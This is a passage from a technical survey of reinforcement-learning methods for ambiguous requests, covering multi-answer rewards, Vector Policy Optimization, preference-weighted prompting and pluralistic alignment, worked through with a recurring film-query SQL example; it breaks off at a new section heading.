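Answer C in the running example covers both readings of the film query, so it works even if the user never replies. It is worth 0.7 to everyone. Ordinary training on checkable answers does little to encourage C, because a checker that stores one result can't give credit for the second list. Several recent methods allow multiple answers in one response and score the response by how many accepted answers it contains.

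### Pairs of interpretation and answer

Saparina and Lapata train a model to write up to five pairs, each made up of an interpretation and the answer that follows from it. A good response to the film query has two pairs. One says that the budget applies to both genres and gives that SQL query, and the other says that it applies only to thrillers and gives the other query. For a clear request, the model should write a single pair. Training goes as follows:

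1. The model reasons about possible readings, then writes its pairs one after another.
2. A program compares each answer with every accepted answer in the data. Two SQL queries have a similarity of 1 if they return the same result and 0 otherwise. For questions about a text, the similarity is the overlap in words, from 0 to 1.
3. The program matches predicted answers to accepted ones, each at most once, so that the total similarity $S$ is as high as possible. A model therefore can't earn credit twice by repeating an answer.
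4. The program turns $S$ into a reward, and a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

The reward takes one of two forms:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{S}{\text{number of accepted answers}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{S}{\text{number of predicted answers}}$$

The reward is recall if the data contains several accepted answers and precision if it contains only one. Nobody has to write example interpretations or clarifying questions, because the reward depends only on the answers.

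Suppose the model gives one of three responses to the film query, the last of which adds a query that ignores the budget.

| Response | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and a spurious third answer | 1 | 0.67 |

The film query has two accepted answers, so the reward is recall, which doesn't penalize the spurious answer. Precision would penalize it, but would give A alone the same score as A and B together, so it wouldn't encourage the model to add a second reading. On a clear request such as "Show horror films with a 20M budget", the reward is precision, and one extra answer halves it. Training therefore penalizes spurious readings only on clear requests, and the model has to generalize from these to ambiguous ones.

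A single reward can encourage a model to cover every reading and discourage it from adding spurious answers. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trained question-answering models with a reward based on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The three responses in the table would have F1 scores of 0.67, 1 and 0.8. The reward compresses these to 0.87, 1 and 0.92, so the spurious answer lowers the reward, but by less than a missing reading does.

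### Three ambiguous requests for every clear one

Most datasets contain far more clear requests than ambiguous ones. Saparina and Lapata repeat the ambiguous examples until they outnumber the clear ones by three to one. Without this step, the share of ambiguous questions for which the model gave every accepted answer fell from 61.0% to 15.5% on one dataset and from 74.1% to 9.2% on another.

Saparina and Lapata attribute the drop to the training signal, in which clear examples are easy and plentiful and so reinforce the habit of giving one answer. A simple calculation supports this for a model that can't tell ambiguous requests from clear ones but whose first answer is always right. If a share $p$ of requests have two accepted answers, listing two answers earns $p + 0.5(1-p)$ on average, and giving one earns $0.5p + (1-p)$. Listing two is better only when $p$ is above one half. With three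 ambiguous requests for every clear one, listing two earns 0.875 and giving one earns 0.625. In the first dataset's natural mix, where 11% of the examples are ambiguous, listing two earns 0.56 and giving one earns 0.94.

The ratio therefore determines how readily an unsure model lists alternatives. Restoring the natural mix raised precision on clear questions from 40.7% to 82.1% on the first dataset and from 74.7% to 81.7% on the second. A developer would have to choose the ratio to suit real users, most of whose requests may be clear enough for one answer.

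### Results on three datasets

Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage, asked during a conversation. Ambrosia, the source of the film query, contains requests for SQL queries. AmbiQT also contains such requests, but for more complex real-world databases. Saparina and Lapata used it only for testing. In the table, "all readings" is the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the response contained every accepted answer, and "clear" is precision on clear questions. The models are Qwen3 models with 4 or 235 billion parameters.

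| Model | Abg-CoQA, all readings | Abg-CoQA, clear | Ambrosia, all readings | Ambrosia, clear | AmbiQT, all readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, prompted to list readings | 45.5 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| 235B, prompted to list readings | 45.5 | 42.1 | 18.3 | 57.8 | 38.2 |
| 4B, fine-tuned on examples | 20.3 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 74.7 | 9.1 |
| 4B, trained with both rewards | 61.0 | 40.7 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 49.1 |

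The AmbiQT column is the best evidence that the model trained with rewards learned something general. On these unfamiliar databases, it beat a prompted model almost sixty times its size, although the larger model had slightly higher precision (63.2% against 58.2%). Fine-tuning worked fairly well on Ambrosia but was no better than prompting on AmbiQT.

Some of the gain on Ambrosia has little to do with ambiguity. The prompted 4B model found the accepted answer to only 22.0% of *clear* questions when it had to write interpretations, compared with 58.3% when it wrote only answers, so the format was causing errors that training could remove. For stronger models, the main problem is missing readings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 82.2% of clear Ambrosia questions correctly at its highest effort setting, but gave all the readings for only 16.0% of the ambiguous ones. It was not trained on Ambrosia,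 and newer models may do better.

The main weakness is precision on clear Abg-CoQA questions, which was 40.6% before training and 40.7% after, even though precision was the reward for those questions. The response contained the right answer 90.9% of the time, so the model must usually have given at least two answers to a question that has one. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra interpretations are better than a silent mistake where safety is at stake. That is fair when a user asks about a drug dose, but when a user asks for a list of films, the extra answers are mostly clutter.

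Three human annotators also judged each of 172 pairs of interpretations and answers from 60 ambiguous questions. They found that the interpretation fitted its answer in 90.0% of judgments on Abg-CoQA and 91.7% on Ambrosia. They checked only the fit, so a wrong answer with a matching interpretation counted as a success. The failures included interpretations that only paraphrased the request or only said "The question is ambiguous".

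A version of the model that wrote answers without interpretations covered the readings about equally well, reaching 61.8% on Abg-CoQA and 71.8% on Ambrosia. The interpretations mainly help the user, because few people who just want a list of films would know which of the two SQL queries to pick without a label.

Saparina and Lapata also compared this format with clarifying questions. They had the same model ask a clarifying question and a simulated user give every possible reply. This pipeline recovered all the readings for 63.4% of ambiguous Ambrosia questions, compared with 74.1% for the direct list. However, the model had not been trained to ask clarifying questions, and the score doesn't measure the user's effort. The comparison shows that errors build up over several steps, but not which format people would rather use.

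### Rewarding a fixed number of answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach, Multi-Answer RL, in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (which appeared at the ICML machine learning conference as *Escaping the Mode*). They prompt the model to give exactly $K$ different answers after one stretch of reasoning, and the reward is the number of accepted answers. If any two answers match after minor formatting differences are removed, the whole response gets no reward. Without this rule, a model could write its most probable answer three times and get a reward of 3 if that answer was accepted.

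With $K = 3$, a response to the film query with A, B and a spurious answer earns 2, which is the maximum. The model has to fill the third place with something, and on a clear request it would have to invent two wrong answers. Puri and colleagues deal with this by having the model attach a confidence $q_i$ between 0 and 1 to each answer. If $c_i$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for any other, the reward becomes

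$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (q_i - c_i)^2$$

The second term is the Multi-Brier score. It extends the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which trained models to give one answer with a calibrated confidence. If the model assigns confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to A, B and the spurious answer, the penalty is 0.02 and the reward is 1.98. If it assigns 0.9 to the spurious answer instead, the penalty rises to 0.29 and the reward falls to 1.71. An interface could then hide answers with low confidence.

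These confidences don't measure how many users meant each reading. When the training data counts both A and B as correct, the penalty is smallest with a confidence of 1 on each, however users are split. To teach the model the split, each training example would have to record only the answer that one user wanted. If 60% of users want A and the model gives A a confidence of $q$, the average penalty on A is then $0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2$, which is smallest at $q = 0.6$. Such a model could also use its confidences to decide whether to ask for clarification, list several readings or simply answer.

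Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks with $K = 3$ and compared the result with three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. The table shows the versions without confidences.

| Task | Correct answers, single → multi | First-answer accuracy, single → multi | Tokens, single → multi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 1,191 → 677 |
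| Questions with evidence removed (HotPotQA-Modified) | 0.17 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 1,466 → 544 |
| Short Python exercises (MBPP) | 0.98 → 1.35 | 0.29 → 0.49 | 512 → 235 |

The first column is the share of the three answers on the accepted list for diagnosis, and the number of correct programs out of three for Python. Puri and colleagues call the measure "coverage", but on the medical task it is closer to Saparina and Lapata's precision. One patient in the data has nine accepted diagnoses, so a response with three of them would score 1 and still omit six. When Puri and colleagues raised $K$ from 2 to 5, the share fell from 0.78 to 0.62, while the number of correct diagnoses rose from about 1.6 to 3.1.

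The medical model became better at listing plausible diagnoses, but the accuracy of its first answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The scores for the list and the first answer probably use different standards. If both counted the same diagnoses as correct, the second and third diagnoses would have to be right about 97% of the time and the first only 42%. First-answer accuracy may count only the patient's actual condition as correct. Asking for a list, rather than the new reward, seems to cause the drop, because the single-answer model also scored 0.42 when Puri and colleagues simply prompted it for three diagnoses.

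Adding confidences made the medical model much better calibrated. The gap between its stated confidence that at least one diagnosis was right and how often that was true shrank from 0.13 to 0.02, but on the questions with missing evidence, the gap was still 0.44. The model's confidences in its three answers tended to add up to 1, which implies that one of them had to be right, but the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time.

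None of the three tasks directly tests multiple readings of an instruction. Removing evidence creates a gap in the model's knowledge, and the Python exercises each have one intended behavior. In one example, two of the three programs presented as different both count digits by converting the numbers to text, and differ only in whether they first store the text in a variable. The medical cases come closest, since the description leaves out details that would separate the diagnoses. The set-level reward would still work just as well if the accepted answers were readings. Vector Policy Optimization builds on this kind of multi-answer generation with several separate scores.

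### Why answers written in sequence vary more

When a model writes several answers in one response, each answer can depend on the earlier ones, whereas separate samples are independent. Suppose a trained model has a 98% chance of giving A to the film query, 1.5% of giving B and 0.5% of giving a broken query. Two separate samples will include both A and B about 3% of the time. If the model instead writes two answers in sequence and never repeats one, only B and the broken query remain after A, so B has a 75% chance of coming next. The response therefore includes both readings about 75% of the time, with no change in the underlying probabilities.

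Writing the answers one after another also makes the reward easier to define, because the whole set is in a single response that ordinary reinforcement learning can score.

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting several solutions to grade-school mathematics problems: sampling them separately, asking for several in one response, and showing the model its earlier solutions and asking for another. For Qwen3-4B, the share of distinct calculation steps was 33% with separate samples, 56% with a single list and 60% with repeated requests. Average accuracy was 91%, 90% and 87% respectively. The comparison favours the list, which contained fewer solutions and so had fewer chances to repeat a step, but repeated requests produced as many solutions as separate sampling did. Repeated requests reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy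 much more, from 94% to 73%.

Writing answers in sequence, rather than sampling them separately, helps most when the list is short. In machine translation, *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) found that when a model wrote two translations separately, the second duplicated the first about 90% of the time, but this almost never happened when it wrote them in sequence. In later rounds, writing in sequence produced more repeats than separate sampling did, though this matters little for a request with two or three readings.

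*The Road Less Traveled* (2025) applies the idea during reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers within one response, so that training doesn't just reinforce the first correct path it finds.

But writing several answers in sequence helps only if the later answers cover new readings. On Ambrosia, ten separate samples from the untrained 4B model never covered all the readings of an ambiguous question. When the same model was asked for several answers in one response, it covered all the readings for 2.3% of ambiguous questions, compared with 71.8% after training to respond in that format. The untrained model could easily write a second answer, but that answer rarely gave the missing reading.

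### Where the accepted answers come from

Saparina and Lapata's method needs training examples with more than one accepted answer. Multi-Answer RL can also train on a single stored answer. It did so on the questions with missing evidence, where a response earned credit if any of its three answers matched the stored one. But if the data stored only A for requests like the film query, B would never earn credit. Saparina and Lapata point out that disagreement between annotators supplies alternatives without extra annotation, as long as someone kept the disagreeing answers. Careless annotators would also add wrong answers to the list, and recall would then reward the model for reproducing them.

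*A²Search* finds alternative answers automatically. Zhang, Niu and colleagues had five search models answer each of 49,938 questions 16 times. They removed answers that meant the same as the stored one, then kept those that at least three of four other models, acting as judges, found to be supported by the evidence. People agreed with the judges on 96% of a sample of 100. This produced alternatives for 19.0% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the extended data reached an average F1 of 48.4% on four benchmarks of multi-step questions, compared with 44.4% for the same training with single answers.

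However, the procedure can only find answers that the search models give. If all five always follow the same reading, the other one never enters the data. One filter makes this problem worse by discarding everything a model wrote if it never gives the stored answer in 16 attempts, on the assumption that it can't solve the question. If A were the stored answer to the film query, this filter would discard a model that consistently and legitimately answers B, although that model is the best source of the missing reading.

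Some of the alternatives are not separate readings either. For a question about where an Ottoman sultan died, the stored answer is Constantinople, and the alternative is a palace in Constantinople. Both are true, and a user would hardly want them as two numbered options. Requests about values raise a different problem, because someone has to decide which perspectives belong on the accepted list.

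### When a list is the wrong response

Recall gives every accepted reading the same weight, so A alone would earn half the reward of A and B together even if users of the film query split 95 to 5. A fairer reward would count the share of users whose reading the response covers and subtract a penalty for each pair after the first, much like Berant and colleagues' penalty on words. With a penalty of 0.3, A and B together earn 0.7 whatever the split, while A alone earns 0.6 at 60 to 40 and 0.95 at 95 to 5. Adding the spurious third answer also lowers the reward by 0.3. This reward requires an estimate of how common each reading is, which few datasets contain.

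People seem to mind the extra reading. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) had three annotators compare a list of all the answers with a clarifying question for each of 100 ambiguous questions. The majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33. All three preferred the list in only five cases, none of which had more than three interpretations. The annotators were judging other people's questions, so a clarifying question didn't delay an answer they needed. The clarifying questions also named every option, as in "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?", so users would still have to read all the interpretations, though not all the answers.

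Listing a complete answer for each reading becomes impractical when a request leaves several details open, because the combinations multiply. If three details have two readings each, three short questions would settle them, but a list would need eight answers, more than Saparina and Lapata's limit of five. They report that about 7% of AmbigQA's questions have more than five interpretations, and one has 41. They suggest offering the most likely interpretations as options and letting the user type something else. A model could also give one complete answer and name the alternative for each open detail, so that the response grows with the number of details rather than the number of combinations.

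Covering several readings is harder for an agent that acts on the user's behalf. It can safely run both film queries because neither changes the database, but it can't send the same payment to two accounts to cover both readings of "pay Alex", or both delete a folder and keep it. It can describe both actions first, but then it has to wait for the user to choose, which amounts to asking a clarifying question.

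## Vector-valued rewards

A vector-valued reward gives each response a list of scores, one per criterion, without adding them up in advance. For the film query, the first score is the response's worth to a both-genres user, and the second is its worth to a thrillers-only user. Response A therefore scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.7, 0.7).

### What a fixed sum loses

Developers usually multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. If the first score has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, A gets $w$, B gets $1-w$ and C always gets 0.7. With equal weights, C scores highest, since A and B each get 0.5. A scores highest only if $w$ is above 0.7, and B only if it is below 0.3. Training on any one of these sums gives the model no reason to keep producing the other two answers. This is fine if the user sees one answer and the weights match users' priorities, but it removes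 useful options if someone can choose from several answers.

Summing also hides differences between responses during training. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that when scores are added before GRPO normalises them, many different combinations of scores produce the same update. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail tests. If one response passes neither test, GRPO makes the same update whether the other passes one or both. The GDPO method normalises each score within the group before adding, so passing both tests gives a response twice the advantage of passing one.

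This does not help with A and B. In any group made up of As and Bs, the normalised values for the second test are exactly the negatives of those for the first, so they cancel when the tests have equal weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method also separates responses with equal totals, such as two that pass only the first test and one that passes only the second, but the values cancel in that case too.

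Changing the weights may not have the intended effect either. Liu and colleagues found that if one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises it regardless of the weights. If the query for one reading were easier to write, a developer might have to weight the other reading very heavily to make any difference.

### Vector Policy Optimization

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO), keep the scores separate and reward a set of answers under many different weightings:

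1. The model writes $m$ answers one after another in a single response, as in Multi-Answer RL. The experiments use three.
2. A program gives each answer its list of scores.
3. The program draws random weightings, with every way of dividing the weight equally likely. The main experiments use 100 per prompt.
4. For each weighting, it finds the answer in the set with the highest weighted sum.
5. The average of these highest sums is the reward for the whole response. GRPO then works as usual, with all responses to a prompt scored under the same weightings.

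For a set $S$, the reward is

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{y \in S} w^\top r(x,y)\Big]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the list of scores for answer $y$, and $w$ is the list of weights.

With two scores, the first weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the response contains A and C, C is better when that weight is below 0.7, and A is better above that. C averages 0.7 over 70% of weightings, which contributes $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ to the overall average. A averages 0.85 over the remaining 30%, which contributes $0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.255$. The total is 0.745.

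| Answers in the response | Best answer as the first weight rises from 0 to 1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| C | C throughout | 0.70 |
| A and C | C up to 0.7, then A | 0.745 |
| A and B | B up to 0.5, then A | 0.75 |
| A, B and C | B up to 0.3, C up to 0.7, then A | 0.79 |

If a GRPO group consisted of these four responses, their advantages would be −1.45, −0.04, +0.12 and +1.37, so the update would favour the response with all three answers. The response with A and B scores only slightly higher than the one with A and C, and their order would reverse if C were worth more than about 0.71 to each user.

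The same advantage applies to every word of the response, so training doesn't single out the answers that produced it. If a response contains answer A, answer B and a second copy of A, training reinforces the useless copy as strongly as B. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues mention assigning credit to each answer separately as a natural extension.

### Which answers an optimal set contains

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call an answer *supported* if there is some weighting under which it beats every other answer. They prove two things about the sets with the highest reward:

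- If the response has room for every supported answer, an optimal set contains all of them, and therefore a best answer for every possible weighting.
- If it has less room, an optimal set fills every place with a different answer, and at least one optimal set consists only of supported answers. Each extra place raises the highest possible reward until all the supported answers fit.

The main step in the proof is showing that a supported answer scores highest across a whole range of weightings. Random weightings sometimes fall in that range, so adding a missing supported answer always raises the average. In the film query, A, B and C are all supported, so a response with room for three answers should contain all of them. A response with room for two should contain A and B. With room for only one, the reward is the ordinary equal-weight sum, and C scores highest.

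A sensible compromise can still be unsupported. If C were worth 0.49 to each user, then under every weighting A or B would score higher, so VPO's objective would never require C, even though it is the only answer with some value under both readings. Every method that scores answers by weighted sums has this weakness.

The proposition describes the best possible sets and does not guarantee that training will find them.

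### Results on four search tasks

The tests cover four tasks in which the reward naturally has several parts:

- **Maze:** find a route to the exit, collect gold and diamonds, and avoid lava. No route within the step limit can reach both the gold corner and the diamond corner.
- **MuSiQue:** answer a question that takes several steps, and cite the paragraphs that support each step.
- **EUREQA:** identify five hidden entities linked in a chain, with one score for each.
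- **ToolRL:** call the right software function, with scores for the format, function name, argument names and argument values.

The table shows the score of the best of 30 answers, averaged over the test prompts. The scores use the same fixed weighting the GRPO model was trained on, so the scoring does not favor VPO.

| Training method | Maze | MuSiQue | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (one answer, fixed weights) | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
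| One answer, random weights | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Several answers, fixed weights | 0.436 | 0.633 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| MaxRL (learns more from rare successes) | 0.464 | 0.776 | 0.237 | 0.846 |
| Max@k (rewards the best of several samples) | 0.577 | 0.802 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| VPO | 0.593 | 0.832 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

VPO did best on three tasks and nearly tied with Max@k on the fourth. With only three answers to choose from, Max@k was ahead on Maze, MuSiQue and ToolRL. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

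On Maze, VPO scored 0.512 with three samples, compared with 0.341 for the base model, so training helped when there were few attempts. But with 30 samples, the base model scored 0.714, higher than every trained model, so even VPO lost some of the base model's ability when the search budget was large.

VPO is also worse without search. In separate runs on MuSiQue, a single answer from the VPO model scored 0.663 on average, compared with 0.735 for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, where each test case is scored separately, GRPO solved more programming problems on the first attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. On 32 of the hardest problems, the best of 30 VPO programs passed 44% of the tests on average, compared with 26% for the best of 30 from GRPO.

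### Why random weights or several answers are not enough alone

Random weights alone barely changed the GRPO results. When a model writes one answer without knowing the weights, the best it can do is aim for their average, which in the film query again favors C.

Writing several answers under fixed weights did worse than GRPO on MuSiQue and ToolRL, although it came close to VPO on EUREQA. The format lets the model write different answers, but the fixed sum scores every answer with the same weights. VPO rewards an answer for scoring best under weightings where the others score poorly.

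Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also checked whether VPO does better only because it scores three times as many answers. On MuSiQue, they gave GRPO three times as many responses per prompt, and GRPO's best of three answers scored 0.763, compared with 0.779 for VPO. Adding random weights or normalising each score separately did not close this fairly small gap. Sampling GRPO at a higher temperature did not close the larger gap at 30 answers.

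Each prompt needs enough random weightings to give a steady signal. On MuSiQue, the best of 30 answers scored 0.688 with one weighting per prompt and 0.864 with four. Using more than four made no clear difference.

VPO did not help when the scores were strongly correlated. On UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts, the scores were five quality ratings from one reward model, including helpfulness and honesty. Their average correlation in VPO's answers was 0.95, and VPO matched GRPO at 50 answers but did worse at one. The usual quality ratings would therefore not separate two readings well, since well-written answers to each would get similar ratings on all of them.

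### Using readings as the scores

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues designed VPO to help search do better on a final objective, which they explicitly assume is known. They did not design it for users with different intentions, so the film calculation above extends the method to a problem they did not test.

The extension requires a list of readings for each training request and a score for every answer under each reading. For SQL, the datasets with several accepted answers could provide both. For a wedding toast, a judge model would have to score how well the toast fits each reading. The number of readings can differ between requests, just as the number of test cases differs between problems in LiveCodeBench.

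The weightings should probably change too, because a both-genres user's true weights are 1 and 0, not 0.6 and 0.4. A weighting of 0.6 and 0.4 describes a system that must pick one answer to show based only on how common each reading is. If the weightings are instead (1, 0) for 60% of users and (0, 1) for the other 40%, A and B together earn 1, A and C earn 0.88, and adding C to A and B gains nothing. C is therefore worth including only if the system, rather than the user, chooses the answer.

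In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) use this kind of reward for images. They list the kinds of image they want, such as mostly red or mostly blue, take the highest score in the set for each kind, and add up these scores. The maximum has to come before the sum because each image's colour scores add up to 1, so adding them within an image first would give every image the same total. Training with this reward raised the average best score per colour from 0.236 to 0.370, while training on images one at a time gave 0.227.

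The method of Onoda and colleagues requires a full list of kinds in advance and a reliable scorer for each. They applied it to perceived race in pictures of people using five categories, and they note that others, such as Middle Eastern or Indigenous, would need their own scores. Applying the method to underspecified instructions would likewise require every reading to be listed in advance and scored reliably.

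*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) starts from prompts that leave the user's preferences open. Its method, ROSA, replaces the single reward with several reward functions and a probability for each. It draws separate samples from the model and rewards the best one under each function. In a small demonstration, one function rewarded output numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other rewarded the opposite parity. The two rewards cancelled out under ordinary training, so the model learned nothing, but with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds of output.

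GX-Chen and colleagues also derive how often the ideal model gives each answer. If A and B are the only answers and 60% of users want A, the ideal model gives A 60% of the time when trained with two samples and 53% of the time when trained with five. More samples shift probability towards B because A is already likely to appear at least once.

### Stating the weights in the prompt

Another approach is to train a model to give one answer that fits preference weights stated in the prompt. *One Model for All* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary preference training, which commits the model to one average preference chosen by the developer. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) similarly describes models that adapt to a user's weights without retraining.

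*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the request, along with a description of each objective. The reward is the sum of the objectives' scores, weighted by the same percentages. When asked about animals to hunt for fun, the trained model gave a list if all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice to check local laws if the weights were equal, and refused if all the weight was on harmlessness.

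The result depends on which reward weights the model is trained on. Near-even weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness they produced only a narrow range of trade-offs. The paper's method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. Training took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate models with different fixed weights, and the trade-offs were as good or better.

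Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues had much less success stating the weights. On Maze, their model ignored the weights and scored 0.205 with three samples, less than the untrained model's 0.341. Given Lee and colleagues' results, this looks more like a failed training run than evidence against the approach.

For the film query, a user who can write "100% thrillers only" has already cleared up the ambiguity and does not need weights. A system could instead set the weights from its own estimate of how common each reading is. Ideally, the model would then give A at 95 to 5 and C at 60 to 40. The prompt would also have to describe the readings, which change with every request. This may be feasible, since Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on one pair of objectives could largely follow weights for another pair when they changed only the prompt.

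### Combining policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, keep the objectives apart until the model generates text. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. All the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. At each step, the system combines their scores for the possible next tokens:

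$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^+ - \gamma z^-, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Here $z_k^+$ comes from the positive policy for reward $k$ and $z^-$ from the negative one. The weights $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ can change at any time without retraining.

If one policy learned to give A and the other B, an equal mix would in theory favour C. Each ideal positive policy is the starting model with every answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r_k/\beta}$, as in ordinary KL-penalised training. Combining two of them equally, without the negative policy, multiplies each probability by $e^{(r_1+r_2)/2\beta}$, the same as training on the equal-weight sum of the rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$ and answers that start equally likely, C gets 79% of the probability. Mixing policies instead of rewards could still make training easier and keep the weights adjustable.

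Combining the policies token by token only approximates that ideal. For the film query, the mixture might explain one reading and then place the bracket for the other. PRISM trains on text that the mixture generates, which may make these mismatches less common.

The results favour PRISM, but by less than the headline figures suggest. With PRISM, 28.4% of a small DeepSeek model's answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were both correct and in the required format, compared with 9.6% for the best alternative. Most of that gain came from formatting, since accuracy alone was 33.0% against 30.8%. For a small Qwen model, the paper reports an overall lead of 8 points, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match the scores being averaged. Recomputing that average reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

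The weights gave some control. In a test with three rewards, for correctness, format and length of reasoning, the model did best on each measure when the weight on that reward was raised. When a user asked to buy film tickets, the model bought them under the correctness-heavy weights but only looked up show times under the other two. Responses took about 5% longer than with a single policy, though computation grows with each added reward. Liang and colleagues set the weights by hand and tested at most three rewards.

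A learned prefix suits an objective such as correctness, which applies to every request. A reading such as "budget for thrillers only" is relevant to very few requests, so a separate policy for each reading would rarely be reused. MAESTRO is more flexible because the prompt can describe the readings in words.

### What the developer and user have to supply

| Method | Needed for training | Needed at the time of use | Output |
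|---|---|---|---|
| VPO, with readings as scores | The readings of each request and a score under each | Someone to choose among the answers | Several answers |
| ROSA | A set of reward functions and their probabilities | Nothing, unless several samples are shown | One answer per sample |
| MAESTRO | A reward and a description for each objective | Weights and descriptions in the prompt | One answer |
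| PRISM | A reward for each objective | Weights for combining the policies | One answer |

VPO doesn't require users to state any weights, but they need to read the answers and recognise the one they meant. VPO's reward doesn't help them do this, because it doesn't check how the answers are labelled.

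## Pluralistic alignment: covering, following and matching different perspectives

Unlike the film query, which is open because the user left out a detail, a question such as "Should I defer to my boss when we disagree?" is open because people with different values would answer it differently. For such questions, researchers train models to cover the reasonable views (Overton pluralism), follow the view a user asks for (steerable pluralism), or match the mix of views in a population (distributional pluralism).

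A model that leans one way isn't always a problem. An assistant can suggest recipes with meat by default, as long as it stops when the user mentions being vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish two effects of training. Under *default collapse*, the model nearly always expresses one view when the prompt doesn't ask for any. Under *steerability loss*, it gets worse at expressing another view when told to. A user can override a narrow default with one sentence, but only if the model is still steerable. Clarifying questions also depend on steerability, since asking which answer the user wants is pointless if the model then gives its usual one.

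### Training models toward one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible, and the answer depends on how comfortable a person is with uncertainty. The researchers trained twelve copies of a model, one toward each side of each dimension. They held back every question about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

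They applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama-3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning with a reward model to Llama-3.1. They then took three measurements on the held-out questions:

- **Default:** the share of questions on which the model favours the trained side when the prompt names no perspective.
- **Steerability:** the share on which it picks the right action for both sides, when the prompt describes one side at a time and orders the model to follow it.
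- **Recognition:** the share on which it can say which action matches each side, when the prompt asks only that.

The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1. The last row describes a repair that the researchers tried afterwards.

| Stage | Default on the trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After fine-tuning toward one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
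| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The results were almost the same for work and family, two topics not covered in training, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

Training also shifted free-form answers toward the trained side, but reduced steerability much less there. A judge model rated how far each answer favored a given side from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on that side. Without instructions, the average score for the trained side rose from 4.0 to 6.1. When told to take the opposite side, the trained models still scored 5.1 for that side, compared with 6.3 before training. So a model that almost never picks the opposing action from a pair can still argue for it, and the fall from 88% to 0.9% overstates how much steerability it has lost.

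The DPO results show most clearly that the default can collapse while the model remains steerable. The default collapsed almost completely at every penalty strength, but steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta = 2$. It fell below 25% at $\beta = 0.05$, which is within the range that developers typically use. (The paper defines $\beta$ the other way round, so the values here are converted.)

Under reinforcement learning, the default on the trained side rose from 52% at $\beta = 0.2$ to 92% at $\beta = 0.001$. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell faster when the KL penalty was weaker (lower $\beta$). In free-form answers the pattern was, if anything, reversed: the final score was 4.3 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 5.4 at $\beta = 0.001$. Some of this may reflect general damage to the models. At $\beta = 0.1$, they put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, compared with more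 than 90% before training, and the judge rejected about three in ten of their free-form answers as malformed. The KL penalty in these runs compared only the two listed actions with each other, so it did little to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

Dierking and colleagues also reversed the labels on some questions, to imitate annotators who disagree. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the default at the weakest penalty was 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 45% reversed, it was 70%. The reward models largely explain this. After training on the 75/25 data, they preferred the majority's side on almost every question, including the training questions with reversed labels. After training on the 55/45 data, they preferred it on about two thirds. Each question had only one label, so this differs from a split vote on a single film query, but here too the model almost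 always favored a side that had only a moderate majority in the data.

### Failing to recognise a view, or refusing to give it

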